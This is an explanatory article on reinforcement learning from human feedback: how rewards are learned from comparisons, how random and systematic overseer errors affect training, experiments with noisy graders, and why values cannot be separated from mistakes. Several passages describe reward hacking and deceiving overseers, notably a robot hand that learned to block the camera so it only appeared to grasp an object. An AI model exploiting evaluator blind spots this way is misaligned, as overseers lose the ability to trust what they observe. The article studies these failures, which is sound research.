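# Learning from imperfect human feedback in reinforcement learning

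## How an objective is learned from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It suits tasks whose goal nobody can write down as a formula. People compare, rate or correct what the system does, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the system then trains to score well by those predictions. Researchers first tried the method on video games and simulated robots. It became famous with the chatbot ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training large language models (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

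Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. Human feedback on the system's behaviour is imperfect because the people who give it get tired, share prejudices, see only part of what the system did, or know less about the task than the system does. Whether training can still lead to good behaviour depends on the kinds of mistakes they make and on how the learning method handles them.

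### States, actions, reward and return

Lambert introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature. The *action* is to turn the heater on or off. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as always turning the heater on when the room is below 70°F. The *reward* is a number received at every step, here 1 if the temperature is within 2° of the target and 0 otherwise.

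Suppose the room starts at 66°F, gains 2° per step with the heater on, and loses 2° per step with it off. A run lasts three steps. The policy just mentioned takes the room to 68°, 70° and back to 68°, and earns a reward of 1 at each step. The *return* is the total reward over the run, with later rewards usually counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return here is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and no policy can do better. A thermostat that flips a coin at every step has an average return of 1.13.

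That 1.13 is the value of the state "66°F" under the coin-flipping policy. A *value function* gives the expected return from a state if the system follows a certain policy from there on. It can also give the expected return from taking a particular action first and then following the policy. Switching the heater on first and then flipping coins has a value of 2.06, while leaving it off first has a value of 0.20. *Regret* is how much less return a policy gets than the best possible one, so the coin-flipping policy's regret is 2.71 − 1.13 = 1.58.

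The thermostat is easy because its reward can be written in one line. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper from which modern RLHF descends, gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of harder tasks. A simple formula for either task will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person who wrote it. The *true reward* is the score that would capture what designers or users want, if anyone could write it out in full. Any score that stands in for it is a *proxy reward*, and a proxy made by fitting a function to feedback is a *learned reward*, or reward model.

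The theory assumes that a true reward exists. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a true reward may not exist for matters of taste, where people's preferences can be inconsistent. Most of the mathematical results below cover the simpler case where one exists.

### Kinds of feedback

The *overseer* is the person, model or program whose judgements train the system. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines most of the common forms of feedback an overseer can give, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) adds interventions such as switching a robot off.

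| Feedback | What the overseer provides | What a learner can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A whole run of good behaviour | This run is about as good as any the overseer could have shown |
| Rating | A score, say from 1 to 10 | An estimate of the run's return |
| Comparison | A choice between two runs | The chosen run has the higher return |
| Correction | An improved version of a run | The new version beats the original |
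| Intervention | A stop in the middle of a run | Stopping there beats letting the system carry on |

Jeon and colleagues noticed that nearly all of these kinds of feedback are choices from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are explicit. With an off switch, the person implicitly chooses between pressing the button and doing nothing. Pressing it is evidence that the robot would get a higher return by standing still from that moment on than by doing what it was about to do. Treating feedback as a choice lets one learning method use very different kinds of behaviour, but when the options are implicit, the learner has to guess them and may guess wrong. For example, if a robot's controls allow only clumsy steering, a learner that assumes the demonstrator could have steered smoothly may wrongly infer that they prefer clumsy steering.

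Comparisons are the most common form of feedback in practice. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give them more easily than absolute scores in some tasks. Comparisons also require less skill than demonstrations, because someone who could never steer a simulated robot through a backflip can still tell which of two attempts looks more like one.

### The Boltzmann-rational overseer

Overseers do not always pick the better of two runs. The usual assumption is that they pick it more often the larger the gap in return. For two runs A and B with returns G(A) and G(B),

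P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

where β measures how reliable the overseer is. With β = 1, two equally good runs split the votes evenly, a gap of 1 gives the better run 73% of them, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. As β approaches zero the overseer is flipping a coin, and as β grows the mistakes vanish. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Statisticians know the formula as the Bradley–Terry model. An overseer who chooses this way is *Boltzmann-rational*, and the idea stretches to any number of options if the probability of each is proportional to exp(β × return).

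Jeon and colleagues derive the rule by assuming only that a person's choices fall, on average, within a fixed margin of the best option, and then taking the probability distribution that assumes least beyond that. This justifies using the rule as a default but isn't evidence that people follow it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) say the assumption that people do is false in practice, though they consider it optimistic. Christiano and colleagues had already modified the rule in 2017 to account for people occasionally making mistakes even when the answer is obvious. They assumed a 10% chance that a person responds at random, so their model gives even the clearly better option at most a 95% chance of being chosen.

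### What ideal comparisons reveal

Suppose the overseer is exactly Boltzmann-rational, sees every run in full, and answers each comparison as many times as anyone likes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines *identifiability*, which is whether unlimited feedback of this kind would single out the true reward or leave several candidates that fit equally well.

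The argument for returns is short. With unlimited answers, the share of votes for A settles at the probability P in the formula above. Each gap in return corresponds to exactly one P, so the learner can work backwards:

G(A) − G(B) = (1/β) × log(P / (1 − P))

If A wins 80% of the time and β = 1, the gap in returns is log 4, or about 1.39. If we set one run's return to zero, comparing every other run with it gives the remaining returns. Only a constant added to every return is still unknown, and it can't change which policy is best because it shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount. If β is unknown, the scale of the returns is unknown too, but this also doesn't change the ranking of policies.

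Comparisons do not determine the reward at each step. A designer could give the thermostat a bonus for entering a state and take it back, adjusted for discounting, when it leaves, without changing the total reward. This ambiguity does no harm when finding the best policy in the same environment. Comparisons also leave the reward unconstrained for events that cannot happen in the training environment, which matters if someone uses the learned reward in an environment where those events can happen.

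Oddly, the result depends on the overseer making mistakes. Take three runs with returns of 0, 1 and 10, and another three with returns of 0, 9 and 10. An overseer who never errs ranks both sets identically, so only the order of the returns can be learned from the answers, not their sizes. The sizes matter because a policy may have to choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even gamble on the two extremes, which is worth 5 on average. It should gamble if the middle outcome is worth 1, but not if it is worth 9. A Boltzmann-rational overseer confuses close pairs more often than distant ones, so the sizes can be inferred from how often it errs. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Lang and colleagues prove that the result can also fail when the overseer does not see everything.

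### The training procedure, step by step

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that became standard for language models, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner. The vocabulary is much simpler for language models because the state is the user's prompt, the action is the entire answer, and each answer gets one reward, so reward and return are the same.

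Before collecting comparisons, the team needed a model that could answer prompts. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate such answers on about 13,000 prompts. The trained model was the *base policy*, the policy from which reinforcement learning starts.

The model then produces several answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranks between four and nine of them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so a contractor can provide many comparisons in one sitting. The team gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts, most of them for answers from the imitation-trained models.

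Next the team fitted the learned reward, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. For each pair, training reduces the loss

−log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected)))) )

which is the Boltzmann-rational formula with the network's scores in place of the returns and β set to 1. If the network puts the preferred answer 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13. If it has them the wrong way round by the same margin, the loss is 2.13. Over many pairs, the cheapest way to keep the loss down is to give scores whose gaps match how often people prefer one answer to another.

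In the last step people drop out. The model answers some 31,000 prompts, the learned reward scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximises has two parts:

average learned reward − λ × KL(trained policy ‖ base policy)

The second part is a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and λ sets its strength. *KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions P and Q over possible outputs x,

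KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over all outputs. In words: let the trained policy P produce outputs, note for each one how many times likelier P makes it than the base policy Q does, and average the logarithms of those ratios. If the two policies agree exactly, the result is zero. Say there are only two possible answers and the base policy gives each of them 50%. Training that shifts the split to 90–10 costs 0.37. If the base policy had given the eventual favourite only 1%, pushing it to 90% would cost 3.82, about ten times as much. The penalty is therefore mild for choosing among things the base policy already does and steep for things it almost never does. Swapping P and Q changes the number, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, although practitioners often speak of it as one.

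Teams can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers. In the 2017 experiments, the policy acted, people compared clips one or two seconds long, and the reward model updated, all continuously and at the same time. A task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of a person's time.

Feedback of this quality can clearly be useful. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and that the reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data about 70% of the time. Yet people preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, in 85% of cases. However, the 85% measures the approval of people much like those who supplied the training data, so it would not reveal an error that all of them shared.

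### Base policies and teacher policies

Training often relies on an existing policy, known broadly as a *reference policy*, though much of the technical literature uses the term only for the base policy, as in the KL penalty above. A *teacher policy* is the behaviour of a person or program whose actions, corrections or values the learner uses as a guide. A driver who takes the wheel from a self-driving car is a teacher. So are the specialist models in a recent recipe that Lambert describes, in which developers train separate experts in different skills and then have a single student model learn from all of them.

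The same behaviour can serve first as a teacher's demonstration and then as the base policy. InstructGPT's contractors were teachers when they wrote example answers, and the model trained to imitate them became the base policy. The distinction matters because a weak teacher recommends the wrong behaviour, whereas a weak base policy rarely produces good behaviour for the overseer to see and reward.

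### Four ways an overseer can be imperfect

A *random error* is a mistake whose likelihood depends on no feature of the behaviour except its true quality. A Boltzmann-rational overseer makes errors of this kind, which become rarer as the gap in return grows and do not depend on style or topic. Inattention and haste are common causes, and Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that paying evaluators per example rewards haste.

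A *systematic error* depends on some feature of the behaviour or the situation. For example, an evaluator who likes confident answers will overrate them whether or not they are correct. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of these errors. Agreement between labellers is a poor test for them, because people with the same bias tend to agree. Some systematic errors are also *exploitable*, meaning that they favour the policy and the policy can learn to trigger them.

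Human evaluators can misjudge behavior when they don't have enough information about it. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The evaluators saw only flat images, and the hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, where it appeared to have grasped it. The images did not contain the information needed to tell the difference, so the error was not due to carelessness.

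Even an overseer with full information and unlimited time may lack the skill to judge well. In another experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors despite having no time limit. Still, an overseer who isn't skilled enough to demonstrate a task may be able to compare attempts at it, as the backflip example shows.

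These categories overlap. "Random" and "systematic" describe the pattern of mistakes in the data, whereas limited sight and lower skill are causes of mistakes, and both tend to produce systematic ones. The distinctions still matter because the remedies differ. Collecting more labels averages out random errors, but it would not have helped with the robot hand, which needed a second camera.

### Where trust can fail

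Three steps connect what people want to what a trained policy does. All four imperfections enter at the first step, when people express their values as feedback.

The second step, from feedback to the learned reward, can produce a wrong result even when people answer sincerely and carefully. There may be too little data, or several rewards may fit the data equally well. The learning method may also assume that people's choices are Boltzmann-rational when they choose in some other way, which is called *misspecification*.

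In the third step, reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise the learned reward. This can lead to behaviour unlike anything an overseer has judged, where the learned reward is little more than a guess. Training past the point where the true reward stops rising is called *overoptimisation*. Christiano and colleagues found that gathering comparisons throughout training, instead of all at the start, kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward, because people could see the new behaviour and rate it lower.

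That remedy works only if the overseer can recognise the bad behaviour on sight. The evaluators of the robot hand could not, so a better-fitted reward and a stronger optimiser would only have produced a hand that blocked their view more reliably.

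## Random errors in feedback

An overseer who makes random errors still favours the better option on average, so a learner with enough feedback can usually recover the right ranking. The errors increase the time and data needed more than they reduce quality. Simple algebra shows why, and experiments with deliberately corrupted feedback mostly agree, though learners can tolerate only so much error.

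### Flipped comparisons

Suppose an overseer would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, but a slip, such as a click on the wrong button, reverses the choice with probability ε. The label favours A if the overseer preferred A and did not slip, or preferred B and did. Adding the two probabilities gives

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Suppose A is preferred to B with probability p, and each label is flipped at random with probability ε. A then wins a share p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p of the labels. With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74% instead of 90%. The order of every pair is preserved as long as ε is below ½, because p′ − ½ equals (1 − 2ε)(p − ½) and so has the same sign as p − ½. At ε = ½ the labels carry no information, and above ½ they favor the less preferred option.

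Random flips shrink the inferred gap in return. With β = 1, the learner computes this gap as log(p / (1 − p)), which gives 2.20 from the clean labels but only 1.05 from the labels with random flips. Small gaps are multiplied by about 1 − 2ε. Large gaps shrink more, because p′ can't exceed 0.8 here, which caps every inferred gap at 1.39.

This uneven shrinkage can matter when a policy's choices involve risk. Suppose three runs have true returns of 0, 2 and 5. An even gamble between the worst and the best has an expected return of 2.5, which is better than the middle run. A learner that compares each run with the worst one infers from the flipped labels that the middle run returns 0.99 and the best returns 1.36. It therefore values the gamble at 0.68 and wrongly prefers the middle run. More labels won't help, because the estimates converge to the wrong values. A learner that knew ε could correct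 the error by recovering p as (p′ − ε) / (1 − 2ε). Christiano and colleagues make this kind of adjustment when they allow for 10% random answers, which corresponds to ε = 5% because half of those answers are right by chance.

When only the order of the options matters, more data can make up for random flips. If each comparison is flipped with probability ε, telling a close pair apart takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, which is 2.8 times as many at ε = 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

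### Pass/fail feedback

Many systems learn from verdicts on single answers instead of comparisons. A *false positive* passes a wrong answer and a *false negative* fails a correct one, and the two can have different rates. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0, a correct answer earns 1 − (false-negative rate) on average, and a wrong answer earns the false-positive rate. The difference is what a policy gains by being correct:

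J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A perfect grader has J = 1. A grader that passes 70% of all answers regardless of quality passes 70% of wrong answers and fails 30% of correct ones, so J = 1 − 0.7 − 0.3 = 0. If J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than correct ones. When both error rates equal ε, J is 1 − 2ε, the same factor as for comparisons.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does to training with a popular algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to the same question, scores them, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and the others less likely. Let w be the share of wrong answers the policy gives to a question. In the simplest version of the model, with one kind of right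 answer and one kind of wrong answer, w changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η × (J / σ) × w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is below zero, they take over. At exactly zero the policy drifts without improving. Noise that leaves J positive therefore changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, and at J = 0.5 training should take roughly twice as long.

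### Experiments with deliberate errors

Automatic checkers are convenient for testing the effect of random errors, because researchers can flip a known fraction of the verdicts and compare the result with a run where none are flipped. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python programming problems, with unit tests as the checker. They trained for 1,410 steps at each noise setting, repeated every run five times, and measured the share of 594 new problems the model solved on its first attempt, which was 12.8% before training.

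| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear, and a grader only slightly worse than chance destroyed the model's ability. The evidence that noise doesn't change the final performance is weaker, since the noisy runs were still well behind the clean one when training stopped.

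False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J. Rad and colleagues take this as support for their theory, although the theory predicts that in late training wrong answers disappear faster when there are no false negatives. The σ in their equation is a likelier explanation. When the model gets a question wrong 87% of the time, a grader with only false positives passes 70% of the wrong answers, so most of the answers it passes are wrong. σ is then 0.44, compared with 0.19 for a grader with only false negatives, which makes the push towards correct answers less than half as strong.

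Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on 374 short Python problems. For each question, they reversed every test result for all 16 answers together with a chosen probability. The model's best average score on 90 new problems was 0.900 with clean feedback, 0.896 with 20% flips, 0.880 with 30% and 0.817 with 40%. These figures are rough because there were so few test problems, and the confidence interval at 20% allows a loss of 2 points. At 50%, the flipped results carried no information, but the score was 0.599, still above the untrained model's 0.487, because the model also learned from a penalty for answers without a proper code block, which stayed in place.

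The team also tried 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates, each from 5% to 50%, with little replication. The best score fell below 0.86 only where both rates were at least 40%. These results can't show which kind of error is worse because of how the errors were generated. One random draw decided whether to fail all the answers to a question, and another decided whether to pass all the wrong ones. If only one of these happened, every answer got the same score, giving GRPO no differences to learn from. If both happened, the scores reversed. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the probabilities of these outcomes, so any difference between a pair of runs with swapped rates is due to chance or a side effect of the formatting penalty.

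In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) also reversed rewards question by question, using mathematics problems. Before training, their Qwen-2.5-7B model solved about 5% of MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. It peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and at 72.02% with rewards reversed on 40% of questions. Training failed at 50%, where J = 0. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, fell to 0% with rewards reversed on only 30% of questions. J is 0.4 at that rate, so the theory predicts slow learning rather than collapse.

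### What limits the tolerance

Lv and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the two models had learned before reinforcement learning began. To test this, they rewarded Qwen for phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking its answers. Its accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, then declined as its reasoning grew too long to finish. Most of the improvement evidently came from bringing out habits the model already had, which doesn't require accurate feedback.

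Results with Qwen models are a doubtful guide to how well noisy feedback can teach a model something new. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, describes an experiment in which completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the reason, but Qwen may have seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, while a Llama model could reconstruct only 3.8%. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

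Wrong answer keys produce a similar split between model families. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced correct answers with each model's own most common wrong answer, which made the errors systematic. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the keys were wrong, while Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems. Zhu and Kang (2026) found in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that wrong labels of this kind lowered accuracy by 8–10% compared with clean data. Training on only wrong labels did no better than rewarding the format of the answer, so a model that improves despite bad labels may have learned nothing from them.

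The effect of random errors also depends on whether they affect whole questions or single answers. At a 10% error rate, Plesner and colleagues found that reversing the feedback on all the answers to a question lowered the score by about 1 point. Reversing it on individual answers lowered the score by 3.6 points, and reversing individual test results lowered it by 4.6. GRPO learns from differences within a group of answers to the same question. If an error reverses the feedback on a whole group, the update goes in exactly the wrong direction, but nine correct updates outweigh it. Errors in single answers scramble the order within many more groups. Lv and colleagues had argued the opposite, that errors in single answers would merely slow learning. They used a different algorithm, and most of the measurements by Plesner's team rest on one or two runs, so the question isn't settled.

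Real training also stops after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning produces a worse final policy. The KL penalty has a more lasting effect, because training settles at a balance between increasing the reward and staying close to the base policy. Suppose the base policy gives each of the two answers from the start of this section a probability of 50%. With λ = 1, the best trade-off puts 90% on the better answer when the learned reward gap is 2.20, but only 74% when noise has shrunk the gap to 1.05. Training for longer would not change these probabilities, though a smaller λ would. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with a fixed budget and a KL penalty in which random flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

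Training seems to tolerate less error from learned reward models than from mathematics checkers. Lv and colleagues trained the same model on open-ended questions using reward models of different accuracy. The policy trained with an 85%-accurate reward model beat the one trained with a 75%-accurate model by a net 4% of comparisons, and the one trained with a 65%-accurate model by a net 25%. The least accurate reward model also gave scores that were bunched closely together, so lower accuracy may not fully explain the larger gap.

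### Correcting for known error rates

A learner that knows the error rates can undo their average effect. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, did this for AI systems that operate a computer by clicking and typing. A second model looked at the final screenshot and judged whether the system had completed its task. They replaced each verdict r, which is 1 or 0, with

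corrected reward = (r − false-positive rate) / J

If a judge has a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, then J = 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. The corrected reward is 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14 for a pass and −0.2 / 0.7 = −0.29 for a fail. A real success therefore receives an average reward of 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and a real failure receives an average of 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, the same as with a perfect judge.

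To estimate the error rates, the team set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks and labelled the outcomes correctly. Training on the corrected rewards raised success rates across three test suites by an average of 12.6 percentage points over the untrained system and 5.1 points over training on the raw verdicts.

If error rates are the same everywhere, the correction only shifts and stretches the reward, so it can't change which of two outcomes earns more on average. GRPO's rescaling would cancel the correction, and Gupta and Joshi note that versions for GRPO apply it after the rescaling. The correction is more useful when error rates differ between groups of tasks, because it puts their rewards on a common scale. Sumyk and Kosovan estimated separate error rates for macOS, Windows and Linux.

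The method assumes that J is positive and that errors depend only on whether the answer is really correct. Dividing by J magnifies chance fluctuations as J approaches zero. The estimated error rates must also stay accurate as the policy changes, which is difficult. In one case Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. They also report that a related correction failed on wrong labels that followed the model's own mistakes, even when given the true error rates. Nobody has tested these GRPO corrections against errors that the policy learns to trigger.

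### How uneven noise becomes bias

Random errors do more harm when they are more common for some qualities than for others. Suppose people care equally about an answer's accuracy and clarity. When two answers differ in only one of these, a careful judge prefers the better one with probability 0.9, which corresponds to a true gap of 2.20 in both cases. Overseers make the wrong choice 5% of the time when the answers differ in clarity, which is easy to see, and 40% of the time when they differ in accuracy, which is hard to check.

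| Quality | Error rate | Share of labels for the better answer | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 5% | 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.9 = 86% | 1.82 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 58% | 0.32 |

In the learned reward, accuracy counts about a sixth as much as clarity. A careful judge would be indifferent between an accurate but muddled answer and a clear but inaccurate one. If the learned reward adds the two qualities together, it scores the clear answer 1.49 higher, which implies that people would choose it 82% of the time. This bias comes entirely from the difference in error rates, since the overseers' mistakes were random and none of them preferred clarity to accuracy. Collecting more labels makes the learner more confident in the biased reward without correcting it.

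Uneven error rates are common in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of its problems, where accurate feedback would probably help a model most, but 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Rule-based checkers wrongly reject about 7–14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42–65% in general science.

In principle, correcting each kind of comparison by its own error rate would restore both gaps to 2.20. But this requires knowing which quality decided each comparison and how often overseers misjudge it, and measuring the error rate for the quality that is hard to check requires a trustworthy judge of that quality. Methods that try to spot bad labels automatically aren't a reliable substitute. Gupta and Joshi mention experiments in which noise that depended on features of the behaviour badly degraded a leading noise-robust method,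 and a method with no protection against noise often did better.

### Regret with several imperfect sources

Theorists study how much loss is unavoidable when comparisons are imperfect, even for the best possible learner. They measure this loss as regret, summed over training. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of comparisons, the average regret per comparison falls towards zero.

Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, consider an overseer whose errors can point in any direction but shrink with practice, in proportion to t^(ρ−1) by round t. They prove that worst-case regret over T rounds is at least on the order of √T or T^ρ, whichever is larger. Over 10,000 rounds, √T is 100. If errors shrink as fast as 1/√t, then ρ = 0.5 and T^ρ is also 100, so the errors don't increase the order of the regret. With ρ = 0.75, errors in the last round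 are still a tenth of their original size and T^ρ is 1,000.

Asking several people is a natural response to unreliable feedback. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, work out how much it can help. In each of K rounds, M sources compare the learner's behaviour with that of a fixed benchmark policy. Every source may deviate from an ideal judge, but its deviations in the probability of preferring the learner's behaviour add up to no more than ω over all the rounds. Here, regret measures how much less often an ideal judge would prefer the learner's behaviour to the benchmark than it would prefer the best policy's. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, their algorithm guarantees regret of at most

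√(K / M) + ω

and they prove that no algorithm can do better in general. More sources average out the chance element in the labels, which is the first term, but do nothing about ω. Take 10,000 rounds in which every source is off by one percentage point throughout, so that ω = 100. Going from 4 sources to 100 cuts the first term from 50 to 10 and the total from 150 to 110.

To achieve this, the algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it is very uncertain about, so that bias in them cannot spread. Pooling the labels and treating them as unbiased can be far worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case where the regret of that approach grows like ω√K until it reaches its maximum, K. With the same numbers, the regret reaches 10,000, which is about as bad as learning nothing.

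These are worst-case results, and ω counts every deviation from the ideal judge, harmful or not. Flipping 20% of labels at random moves a 90% preference to 74%, a deviation of 16 points in every round, yet the better option still wins. If all the sources instead lean consistently towards the wrong option by one point, ω is 1% of K, and in the worst case the learner keeps losing about one point per round, no matter how long it trains or how many sources it uses.

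## Can a person's values be told apart from their mistakes?

A learner can correct an overseer's errors if it knows how often they happen, but it can't work that out from the labels alone. Suppose answer A wins 90% of its comparisons with answer B. The overseer may prefer A 90% of the time and never make a mistake, or prefer B 90% of the time and click the wrong button every time. Both explanations predict the same labels, so collecting more of them won't help the learner choose between the two. Anyone would reject the second explanation, but only by relying on what they already know about people.

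Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the ambiguity between values and mistakes affects every kind of behaviour, and argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't remove it. They write about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers the reward behind a person's behaviour. Choosing a label is behaviour too, so the argument also applies to RLHF.

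### Planners and rewards

The first premise is that behaviour comes from two hidden parts. A *reward* R scores what happens by how much the person wants it. A *planner* p is the way the person turns that reward into action, including every shortcut, false belief and slip. Together they produce the person's policy π:

p(R) = π

The Boltzmann-rational rule is one planner. Always choosing the worst option is another.

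The argument also assumes that the learner has no evidence except behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann make the learner's task as easy as possible by letting it know how the environment works and the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. Watching for longer can't help, because the learner can already predict every action.

If the learner assumes nothing about the planner, any reward fits the behaviour. The learner can pair any reward with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy π. This pair predicts every action correctly, so no observation can refute it.

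### Five explanations for a lost queen

A chess player moves her queen to a square where a bishop can take it, and she loses the game. Most people would conclude that she wanted to win and overlooked the bishop. Four other combinations of a goal and a way of choosing moves also fit this move and every other move she would ever make. The last column of the table shows how a machine that accepted each explanation would play on her behalf.

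| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What the machine would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To win | Sensibly, but she overlooks some threats | Keep the queen safe |
| Perfect planner | To make exactly the moves she makes | Always takes the highest reward | Lose the queen in the same way |
| Perverse planner | To avoid exactly the moves she makes | Always takes the lowest reward | Make any other move |
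| Indifferent planner | Nothing | Makes the same moves whatever the reward | Anything at all |
| Ordinary, negated | To lose | Works against her own wishes, but overlooks some threats | Lose as fast as possible |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the perfect, perverse and indifferent pairs degenerate. Each simply copies the behaviour into the reward or the planner. The last row reverses both the reward and the planner of the ordinary explanation. In this version she wants to lose but usually fails to, and giving away her queen was one of her rare successes.

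If a machine can't tell which reward is correct, no policy can guarantee it low regret, meaning a small shortfall from the best achievable score. Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the machine is strong enough to force any result. If the player might want either to win or to lose, aiming for a draw has a regret of 1 in both cases, while guessing wrong has a regret of 2. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy, some possible reward makes the regret at least half the largest possible.

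The ambiguity also affects machines that influence the people they learn from. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses another. The switch may have changed what the agent wants, or made it act against what it still wants. Similarly, an advertising system might manipulate people into buying a product and infer that they really like it.

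### Why simple explanations do not win

Results of this kind, known as no-free-lunch theorems, usually lose their force once a learner prefers simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. The degenerate pairs seem contrived, so one would expect their programs to be long. A short construction shows otherwise:

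1. Take the shortest pair that fits the behaviour, and call its length K bits.
2. Add an instruction to run its planner on its reward, which produces the policy.
3. Add an instruction that turns the policy into a degenerate pair, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does".

If the added instructions take c bits, every degenerate pair is at most K + c bits long, so none is much longer than the shortest possible explanation. The negated pair differs from the ordinary pair only by a minus sign in front of the planner and another in front of the reward, so their lengths are within a few bits of each other.

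The proof assumes a programming language that can express these instructions briefly. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true pair, but only if they already knew the true pair. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, since an indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy it copies. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it should still allow others that split the copied behaviour between planner and reward.

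### Is the true explanation more complicated?

The proof limits how long the degenerate pairs can be, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true pair is longer. Their main reason is that the true planner must contain a huge amount of detail about human error. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true planner has to get all such differences right. They add that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that thousands of years of thinking about rationality haven't produced a method for inferring what people want from how they behave.

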